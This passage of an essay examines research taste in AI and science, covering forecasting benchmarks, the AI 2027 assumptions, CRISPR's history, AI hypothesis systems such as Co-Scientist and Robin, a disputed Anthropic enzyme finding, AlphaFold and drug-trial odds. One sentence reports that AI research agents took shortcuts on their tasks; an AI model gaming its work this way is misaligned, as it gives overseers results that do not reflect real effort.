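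GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On the yes-or-no questions it got 49%, where guessing would give 50%. None of the six models got more than 53% on these, and always answering "no" would have got 57%. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of compound strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 thought such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then, but it did.

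The multiple-choice result is more relevant to taste, because someone choosing between experiments needs to know which approach is most likely to work, and much less often whether another laboratory will publish a particular result by December. The proposals are harder to interpret. Graders gave GPT-5.4's proposals only 3.3 out of 10 for matching what scientists did, but a proposal that differs from what they did may be just as good.

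Wu and colleagues also found that the models predicted advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of this gap arises because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten advances each had an even chance of arriving in 2025 or 2029, a sensible forecaster would guess 2027 for all of them. The test would include only the five or so that arrived in 2025, so the forecaster would look two years too pessimistic.

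The human baseline is the weak point of such tests. People checked the questions for a random sample of 200 advances and approved 86% to 97% of them, depending on the question type. But the models' scores are compared with guessing and with always answering no, not with people's scores. Working scientists might also score close to 50% when predicting whether a very specific finding will appear by a given month.

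Before their experiment, Kirgis and his colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict how the AI agents would do, which gives a small human baseline from machine learning. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. So these forecasters, who work on AI research and evaluation, had only a rough idea of what the agents would find hard.

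*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting benchmark from 98,000 recent AI papers. Its tasks include predicting a paper's main contribution, the earlier work it will draw on and how often it will be cited. Citations are a doubtful measure of taste, since they depend mostly on luck in the model of Sinatra and her co-authors. But some of what that model treats as luck may be visible in the idea itself, and a forecaster who could see it would have the skill in question.

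Data from Chen and his colleagues may already allow a better test. Each agent had to describe its method before training and could not revise the description afterwards. This left about 1,600 proposals. Researchers could show pairs of them to people and to models, ask which scored higher, and count the right answers. This would measure taste against a human baseline, at least for experiments that take half an hour. It would not show whether the same people could choose well among runs that take a month.

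### Taste as a number in AI forecasts

Forecasters need to quantify research taste to estimate how much AI would speed up AI research. An agent that codes a hundred times faster than a person but picks poor experiments would waste much of its computing power. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It assumed that the first "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human engineers at coding, would have the research taste of a 25th-percentile researcher at a leading AI company. It also put the taste of such a company's best researchers at about three times that of its median researcher.

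These two figures imply that mediocre taste reduces the value of an experiment surprisingly little. Suppose taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the best researcher is one in a thousand, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation then multiplies the value of an experiment by 3^(1/3.09), or about 1.43. A researcher at the 25th percentile, 0.67 standard deviations below the median, gets about 79% as much from each experiment as the median researcher, or about 73% if the best is only one in a hundred. A large gain in speed would easily make up for that loss.

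Some readers of the forecast have asked whether percentiles of taste mean anything. A percentile needs a group of people and a single scale on which to rank them. If Sourbut is right that taste is specific to a domain, someone may rank near the top for training data and near the bottom for chip design. The agents that Kirgis and his colleagues tested would also be hard to rank, because their first hypotheses were much like the experts' but their judgement about when to give up was worse than a competent student's, and an average would describe neither ability. Epoch AI's list of tasks partly avoids the problem by splitting decisions that need taste into separate items, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

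Luck makes it hard to rank researchers, even on a single scale. By the usual statistical standards, we would need about 680 attempts from each researcher to tell one whose ideas work 10% of the time from one whose ideas work 15% of the time. Telling 10% from 30% would take about 60 attempts each. So an outsider could check the claim of a threefold gap with a reasonable amount of data, but not the difference between the 25th percentile and the median. Someone who leads large training runs may make only a handful of attempts a year, so even a threefold gap would take many years to confirm.

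### Ideas or computing power

People who think that computing power limits the field point out that AI companies could afford to hire more engineers if engineering were the constraint. They also argue that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones, because many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one or interfere with tricks it already uses. On this view, large numbers of fast agents would mostly run small experiments that nobody needs, using up computing power in the process.

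The other side replies that, besides producing small experiments, good engineers reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same GPUs can run more of them. They add that companies compete for engineers about as hard as for scientists. In their view, many researchers have adequate taste, and fast execution matters at least as much.

OpenAI's data contain an accidental experiment on this question. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models' experiments, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they already had other experiments they considered worth running. But nobody reported whether those experiments were as good as the ones they replaced. The best ideas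 may have been waiting for chips, in which case only the Astra work suffered. But if the chips went to experiments that had been low priority for good reason, better ideas would have been worth more than the chips.

Small experiments can sometimes guide larger ones. In work by Chen and his colleagues, methods that agents found on small models still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and it could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That suggests small experiments can accomplish a lot in safety training. It is weaker evidence about making models more capable, where the difference in scale is much greater.

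Chen and colleagues expect the problem to get harder because some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt would be long and expensive. They suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, which would amount to automating taste.

The effects of taste and computing power are hard to separate, because taste changes how much extra computing power helps. With the ten ideas, a team that picks at random doubles its chance of success, from 20% to 40%, by going from two runs to four. The colleague with good taste goes from 60% to only about 70%, because the two best candidates have already been tested and the remaining 40% is spread over eight ideas. A company whose researchers choose well should therefore gain less from more chips, unless it also has a steady supply of new ideas. By contrast, the agents of Kirgis and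 his colleagues stopped with more than half of their model budget left and no better idea of how to spend it.

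## Biology: AI-generated hypotheses and the scarcity of discoverers

The agents that beat human ideas on safety benchmarks could try again every half hour, which biologists can rarely do. Cloning a piece of DNA, a step in almost every molecular biology project, takes up to a week, and animal experiments can take months. A high hit rate matters more when each attempt takes that long. Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, thinks a shortage of people with a high hit rate is a large part of what limits progress in the field.

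### Amodei's argument

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, asks how much faster a field would move if the people in it were cleverer. Sometimes the answer is hardly at all, and he gives particle physics, with its shortage of data, as an example. He thinks biology is different, and his reasons go roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a way to edit genes that biologists adapted from bacteria, or optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them.
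2. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.
4. They often come from small projects that few people thought promising, so money is not the main constraint.
5. Most of them do not depend on one another, so many people could work on them at once.

Amodei concludes that biologists would make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers, and that powerful AI could do the work of those researchers. Biology would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could compress a century into a single year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes a minimum amount of time.

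The fact that the same people make several discoveries fits the Q model, but the model doesn't show whether the cause is skill, equipment or reputation. The point about small projects is incomplete because they greatly outnumber lavish ones, so they could produce most of the big discoveries even if each had a much lower chance of success. Amodei's examples are also all projects that worked.

Even if every step is right, a tenfold rise in major discoveries would not by itself make biology ten times faster. Suppose a century of progress consists of 50 years of work on major discoveries and 50 years of ordinary follow-up work. Doing the first part ten times as fast leaves 5 + 50 = 55 years. To get down to ten years, AI must speed up the ordinary work as well. Amodei expects this, because he imagines AI doing nearly everything biologists do, including directing robots and people in the laboratory.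 His forecast therefore depends on how fast experiments can go as well as on insight.

### CRISPR as a test

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that people had known about it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. His account makes the delay look worse than it was.

| Year | Step | What it needed |
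|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A group at Osaka University reports odd, regularly spaced repeats in the DNA of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium | Sequencing a short stretch of bacterial DNA |
| 2005 | Three groups report that the sequences between the repeats match viruses and other invading DNA | Databases with enough viral DNA to find a match |
| 2007 | Researchers at the food company Danisco show that bacteria become resistant to a virus by storing a piece of its DNA | The match found in 2005 |
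| 2012 | Two groups show that a protein from the system cuts DNA at a place the researchers choose | Several years of work on which molecules the system uses |
| 2013 | Several groups edit genes in human cells | The results of 2012 |

Biologists had known about the repeats for 25 years, but nobody knew that they belonged to an immune system until 2005 at the earliest. Even a brilliant researcher could not have solved the puzzle in 1987, because databases held very little viral DNA. The first complete bacterial genome appeared only in 1995.

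Part of the delay came from a shortage of people who thought the puzzle worth their time. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, was one of the few people studying the repeats from the early 1990s. He found the match with viruses in 2003, but several journals rejected his paper, which appeared only in 2005. By 2012 the shortage was over. Two groups reported the programmable cutting within a few months of each other, and the first reports of edited human cells came out within weeks of each other. More talent at that stage would have saved only months. Perhaps five or ten of the 25 years were avoidable, mostly in the period when few people were studying the repeats.

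Feng Zhang led one of the groups that edited human cells with CRISPR, and he had earlier helped develop optogenetics as a doctoral student. Two of the tools on Amodei's list therefore share an inventor, which supports the claim about repeat discoverers. But Zhang had also trained in a laboratory that built tools, and knowing how to build tools may be a Type 2 skill that he learned there.

### Objections to the argument

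In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that slow experiments are probably the greatest obstacle to biology as a whole, because they limit how many ideas anyone can test. Human cells, for example, divide only about once a day. Biologists cannot reliably predict even whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, so they have to try it. Experiments are also expensive. Making the DNA for one protein of 1,000 amino acids costs hundreds of dollars, and the price of synthetic DNA, which had fallen 200-fold since 2000, stopped falling around 2020. He also thinks tools like CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of cells, which comes from experiments.

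Amodei accepts most of these facts but denies that they are fixed, since clever people can invent faster experiments. McCarty's own suggestions partly support his view. One is to replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Somebody had to think of that, but the remaining task of making the new organism work in thousands of laboratories takes mostly Type 2 skill.

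The blogger cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, objects that discovery also depends on institutions, meaning who shares data, which questions get funding and whether anyone rewards reports of failure. This seems to me the best reply to the claim that discoveries come late, because Amodei's own evidence includes promising work, such as the research behind mRNA vaccines, that lacked support for years. In such cases somebody already had the idea, but the people who decide what to fund and publish lacked good judgement, and adding more inventors would not fix that.

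### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Four recent cases show what AI systems contribute when they propose the ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system of many language-model agents that debate hypotheses, rank them in a tournament of comparisons and revise them (laSexta, *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*).

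Its best-known result concerns how DNA moves between bacteria. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a head that holds its DNA and usually a tail that attaches to a particular kind of bacterium and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, use phages to travel from cell to cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London studied one family of these elements, the cf-PICIs, which build their own heads but no tails. A tail normally fits only a few closely related hosts, yet the same cf-PICIs were found in very different species.

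The group had found out why but had not published the answer. The tailless heads can join with tails from different phages, and the tail determines which species they enter. According to the Greek news site Dnews, scientists had worked on the question for almost ten years, and Co-Scientist arrived at the same hypothesis within days.

The dispute is about how much of the answer the system already had. The researchers gave it a short description of the elements and some of the literature, and asked why this family is so much more widespread than its relatives. The literature included the group's 2023 paper, which reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The group then thought that an element could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. The missing step was that an element could also pick up tails outside the cell, including those of phages that infect other species. Penadés has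 said that all the pieces were in print and that the system put them together.

That makes the step a small one, but the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper did not take it at the time. Their belief about where the tails came from may have held them back, and the system may simply have failed to account for that restriction. The researchers' question also helped, because asking why one family spreads widely and its relatives do not had already picked out the fact that needed explaining, which Battleday and Gershman would call domain specification.

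Combining published findings into new hypotheses is an old method. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, and another linked thicker blood to Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two sets did not cite each other, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. A program can search millions of papers for such links, but it will find a great many, and someone must decide which to test.

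In another Co-Scientist trial, the system listed approved drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers chose which five to test, and three worked on cells in the laboratory, according to Geekweek's *Cyfrowi chemicy z intuicją. Agenci AI drastycznie skracają odkrywanie leków*. That is a high hit rate, but it reflects the choices of both the system and the experts. To separate their contributions, researchers would also have to test drugs picked at random from the list and drugs that the same experts chose without it.

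### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin is a system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Its makers set it to work on the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries. Robin read the literature and proposed making certain retinal cells do more phagocytosis, the process by which a cell swallows and digests debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this and experiments to test them.

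One of the drugs was ripasudil, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK and is approved in Japan for glaucoma. laSexta reports that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, and that retinal cells treated with it did more phagocytosis. Robin also suggested sequencing the cells' RNA to see which genes were active, and the results pointed to possible mechanisms and new drug targets.

The new part, then, was the pairing of an existing drug with a disease. People ran all the laboratory tests and passed the results back to Robin for analysis. Dnews reports the team's estimate that the process took about a two-hundredth of the usual time. That estimate is very unlikely to apply to the experiments, since using AI to design a test doesn't make retinal cells grow faster.

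Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, include Robin among systems for which people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. This slightly understates Robin's role. People chose the disease, but Robin chose which process in the eye to target, which determined what counted as success in the first experiments. It was also the riskiest choice, because nobody yet knows whether more phagocytosis would save anyone's sight. The treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, as the researchers acknowledge in a summary from Nature Asia.

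### An hour of corrections in the MYC case

The protein MYC is poorly regulated in most cancers, and researchers have failed for decades to find a good way to target it. According to Infobae's account of a September 2026 *Nature* feature by Elie Dolgin, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, gave the problem to Co-Scientist one evening in July. By morning it had read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them.

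Clusters of proteins switch on the MYC gene, and Pertl's supervisor had co-founded a company that tries to dissolve such clusters. The surviving strategy was instead to glue the proteins together until the cell can no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said the lab had never thought of anything like it.

Before the run, though, Pertl and Overholt had spent almost an hour correcting the system. It had mistaken the protein clusters for the drug, when they were the target. It had also assumed that clusters always activate genes, when some do the opposite. Without those corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem.

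A program could follow a rule to reverse any strategy that everyone else is using. Telling when the reversal makes biological sense is harder, and Co-Scientist did at least some of that when it rejected the other 107. Infobae mentions no experiment on the idea, so it is unknown whether Co-Scientist judged well.

Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. A single rerun proves little, but it suggests that the laboratory lacked the means to test ideas more than it lacked ideas. That explanation leaves out good advisers' skill at finding problems that are both meaningful and achievable, since Co-Scientist found meaningful problems but not achievable ones.

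King, who builds robot scientists, told *Nature* that the experimental protocols AI produces are usually not very good and are more like recipes. A beginner may not notice what a recipe leaves out. Pertl and Overholt could correct the system because they knew cancer biology. People acquire such knowledge partly through the failed experiments and badly labelled data that AI companies promise to spare them. If students get less of this practice, discoverers could become scarcer while ideas become easier to generate.

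### The disputed enzyme system

The fourth case comes closest to the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind, and his company announced it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They gave it five known examples.

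About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and narrowed them first to about 3,500, then to 20. One agent noticed a regular series of DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic called the system ART. Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for such an analysis, but the agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten working years, so the speed came mostly from running them in parallel.

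Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that, in data another group published in 2022, the repeats gave rise to many small RNA molecules during a viral infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. They have not shown that the supposed enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs or what the system is for. Anthropic said its first experiments suggest that the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is, but Amodei called the finding "preliminary", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports.

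Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says the finding is not new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he came across these enzymes in 2022, called them jumbotrons and had studied them for four years without publishing. He had used Claude for three of those years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had identified the RNA repeats more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same 2022 data. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on the material he shared. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on any user transcripts, and says its biologists have no access to them.

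Mestre accepts that coincidences happen, and the information could have spread in other ways. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many people in the field knew about these systems. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised also filed a patent covering the enzymes. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so at least the enzymes may have been public before Claude searched for them.

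Anthropic could test the suspicion by giving the same prompt and databases to a model it trained before Mestre's group found the repeats. If that model also singled them out, the conversations would not matter. The finding would then be another multiple discovery and evidence that a well-equipped search can find what a specialist found. If the older model missed them, the suspicion would remain, though that might only mean the older model was weaker.

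In either case, the agent was looking at a pattern that biologists had learned to recognise. The Osaka group saw regular repeats in 1987 but could not say what they meant. Twenty years ago, the insight about CRISPR made such repeats interesting, and since then finding them beside an odd gene has been a reason to look closer, for people and for any model trained on the literature.

### What people supplied in each case

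| Case | Who framed the question | Who recognised the good idea | What experiments confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, bacteria | The London group, from an anomaly in its own field | The system proposed it; the group already knew it was right | The mechanism, in the group's own unpublished work |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | The researchers | Experts picked five drugs from the system's list | Three of the five worked on cells |
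| Robin | People chose the disease, Robin the process to target | Cell experiments that people ran | More phagocytosis in retinal cells |
| Co-Scientist, MYC | Two researchers, after almost an hour of corrections | The system kept one idea in 108; the laboratory found it surprising | None reported |
| Anthropic's enzymes | Scientists chose the enzyme family and gave five examples | One agent noticed the repeats; people chose to test them | The repeats produce small RNAs |

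The systems come closest to framing a question themselves when Robin chooses a process and when the agent focuses on the repeats. In both cases, people had already narrowed down the task. None of the five results is a new method like CRISPR, so they provide little evidence yet about whether AI can raise the rate of the discoveries Amodei counts. They do show that proposing plausible hypotheses from the literature is no longer rare or slow.

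### Unwritten knowledge and unrecorded failure

Bisht and colleagues attribute such limits to the texts that language models learn from. Like Georgescu and Narayanamurti, they point out that journals omit unwritten know-how and failed work. They add that an agent cannot fill this gap by searching the literature, because the literature never contained the information.

McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to find out why one of its projects kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Insight about the enzyme would not have revealed the leak. To catch it, Rodriques wrote, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

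The best evidence that failures are worth recording comes from chemistry. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model predicted the conditions for making new ones better than experienced chemists did. That is close to the experiment Georgescu and Narayanamurti proposed, except that nobody trained a matching model on the successes alone. The task was also narrow, and a record of failures is most useful when the same kind of reaction is tried every time. A laboratory's log of failed attempts on MYC would cover many different mistakes, few of them repeated.

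Bisht and colleagues also note that in simulated research, language models could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. cpwalker reports a related weakness in Kosmos, another system from FutureHouse and its partner Edison Scientific. Its statements were accurate 85% of the time when they came from data analysis and 82% when they came from the literature, but only 57.9% when they interpreted the combined results.

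The other argument is that models are too much alike. Companies train them to give answers that people prefer, which makes the answers less varied. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the models gave similar ones. If that holds generally, attempts by different models are far from independent. Bisht and colleagues add that models score below the better half of human participants at linking remote ideas, and they cite Dunbar for the importance of such links. But Dunbar's tapes don't support this well. Nearly all the analogies he recorded stayed within biology, so a model that seldom links distant fields may be missing less than Bisht and colleagues fear.

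The strongest evidence on the other side in 2026 comes from protein design. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview design minibinders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target, and the models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside laboratories tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude also analysed a chemical sample and wrote the report in under 25 minutes, which takes a chemist 30 minutes to an hour. Interpreting the measurements in such an analysis is supposed to require a trained eye, so this counts a little against the claim that models lack the necessary tacit knowledge.

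These results count only a little because Anthropic reported them itself, without outside peer review. Protein design also has unusually good public data for biology and a clear test of success, since a protein either binds or doesn't. And people with their own unwritten skills still made and tested the proteins. The results suggest that a system can do without tacit knowledge where the public data are rich and a contractor can do the bench work, but not that it could have found the gasket.

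The shortage of records of failure may be the easier one to fix. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central register where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis in advance, which would preserve the ones that fail. Zitnik similarly expects AI to keep a record that ties each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it, which software can do routinely.

Scientists' conversations with chatbots about broken code and disappointing experiments probably already form a large informal record of failed work. Training on these conversations might teach models much of what journals leave out. But scientists would have to agree to this, and the enzyme dispute has made that less likely. Mestre, who had built his working life around Claude, told The New York Times that he is "shutting down everything" and moving his projects to other companies' models.

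## Drug development after AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, is the usual example of AI speeding up biology. Battleday and Gershman use this prediction problem as their leading example of an easy problem, but it became easy only after decades of work by biologists. Drug development has not become easy in the same way, because developers can only find out whether a drug helps patients by giving it to them.

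### How biologists made protein folding a well-posed problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it folded back by itself, so its sequence had to contain the information needed to fold it. In principle, then, a protein's shape could be predicted from its sequence. But biologists could determine a particular protein's shape only by experiment, often by firing X-rays at crystals, and this took months or years.

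Researchers put the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that opened in 1971. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presents the second version of the program. It reports about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures, compared with billions of known sequences.

Researchers also agreed on a score. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains the main one, GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted chain over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of a chain is within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is about 89.

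The last ingredient was a contest, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP). According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, John Moult and others set it up in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, and competitors usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Competitors can't tune their programs to the answers or choose which results to report.

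In 2020 AlphaFold's median score at CASP was 92.4, which means its predictions matched experimental structures about as closely as experiments match each other. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that one assessor, Nick Grishin, concluded that the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem "or they cheated somehow". Cheating was hard to believe because the test was blind.

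### What went into AlphaFold

AlphaFold relies on an idea that biologists had used for years. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. When researchers line up the same protein from many species, the positions that change together are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold's designers built a network that keeps a table of every pair of positions and repeatedly updates it from these alignments. Because the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C, they also made the network update each pair using the triangles it belongs to.

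To get more training data, Jumper and his colleagues had an early version predict about 350,000 structures, kept the predictions it was confident about, and trained a new network on these and the real structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised chip cores, which many other groups could have afforded. They also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. This looks more like many good engineering decisions than one leap.

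Later work gives a rough idea of how much of AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from its design and how much from its data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on different amounts of data. With 1,000 protein chains, 0.76% of the full set, it scored 0.64 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. The rebuilt network scored 0.81 with 10,000 chains and 0.83 with the full set.

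This suggests that the newer design helped more than a hundredfold increase in structures. But the comparison favours OpenFold, because the first AlphaFold was tested on CASP's proteins, which the organisers choose to be hard, and OpenFold was tested on a different set. OpenFold also still used alignments, which draw on databases of billions of sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

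In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a general-purpose network, without triangle updates or sequence alignments, on about 9 million structures. It scored 0.837 on an easier benchmark, where AlphaFold 2 scored 0.863, and 0.720 against 0.845 on proteins from the 2020 contest. So scale can replace a good deal of specialized design. However, most of the training structures were predictions by AlphaFold and a similar program, so SimpleFold still depended partly on the design it left out.

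By these accounts, AlphaFold needed excellent Type 2 skill, a large body of shared data and a little computing. If anyone did the hard part, in Battleday and Gershman's sense, it was the people who had decided a quarter of a century earlier what a good prediction was and how to check one. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, from 2024, calls the prediction of single protein domains "nearly solved", although CASP's organisers reported signs of a plateau in some other areas.

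### How long a drug takes and how often it fails

A protein's structure helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but does not show whether blocking that protein will help patients. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, similarly argues that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but made very little progress on the second.

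Companies test the molecule and the bet behind it at different stages. Phase I trials mostly check safety in a small number of people. Phase II trials look for a first sign that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The table shows how long each stage takes and how often candidates get through it. The trial figures come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body, which tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The figure for early work comes from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, so it is only a rough guide.

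| Stage | Typical length | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target to having a drug ready for people | 4 to 5 years | not counted here |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

The trials and the review take 10.5 years, and the early work brings the total to about 15. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) likewise gives up to 15 years, at a cost of $2.6 billion. The four percentages multiply to about 7.9%, the share of candidates entering trials that reach the market. The largest share fails in Phase II, the first real test of the biological hypothesis.

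### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By mid-October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The candidate that has attracted the most attention is rentosertib, from the generative AI company Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico's software picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and then designed the molecule. DonanımHaber reports that early discovery took 18 months and that Insilico tested only 78 molecules.

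The Mexican newspaper Excélsior reports that in a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is promising but uncertain, because the company split the patients between several doses and a placebo, and the comparison involves only a few dozen of them. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase III trial, which will treat 320 people for 52 weeks.

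Insilico presents this as the first Phase III trial of a new drug from generative AI. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI-designed. Generate:Biomedicines had started a Phase III trial in December 2025 of an antibody it engineered with AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with physical simulation and machine learning, had also reached Phase III.

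Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its lead drug in 2025 when early signs that it worked did not hold up. Another Recursion drug looks better, and PharmaVoice reports that it reduced the growths in patients with an inherited bowel disease by a median of 43% in three months. The drug came from Takeda, and Recursion's AI matched it to a new disease, as Robin did with the glaucoma drug.

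In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in trials. The blog post *AI can now design drugs in seconds* reports their finding that 80% to 90% of these drugs passed Phase I, compared with a historical 40% to 65%. They put Phase II success at about 40%, but only about ten molecules had reached that stage, too few to show an improvement. These results fit ProMarket's division, since Phase I mostly tests the molecule. Even if AI never improved the choice of target, an 85% pass rate in Phase I would raise the share of candidates reaching the market from 7.9% to 12.9%, provided the later rates stayed the same.

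Rentosertib does not fit ProMarket's claim well, because Insilico's software also chose the target. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If the Phase III trial succeeds, it will be one example of software making a good biological bet, but it will not show how often software does so.

### Faster design or better candidates

In the model of attempts, these figures describe an attempt that runs from choosing a target to approval or failure. An average attempt lasts 9.3 years, less than the full 15, because candidates that fail stop early. A company working on one candidate at a time would wait an average of 9.3/0.079, or about 118 years, for an approved drug. Companies don't work this way, so the table also gives the wait when twenty independent candidates start together.

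| | One at a time | Twenty at once | Candidates per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current figures | 118 years | 18.2 years | 12.7 |
| Early design instantaneous | 61 years | 12.6 years | 12.7 |
| Phase II success doubled, to 58% | 63 years | 15.5 years | 6.4 |
| Both | 34 years | 10.8 years | 6.4 |

For a company working on one drug candidate at a time, instant design and a doubled chance of success save about the same amount of time. If it works on twenty at once, instant design saves 5.6 years and doubling the chance of success saves only 2.7, because one of the twenty usually succeeds anyway and still has to go through every stage.

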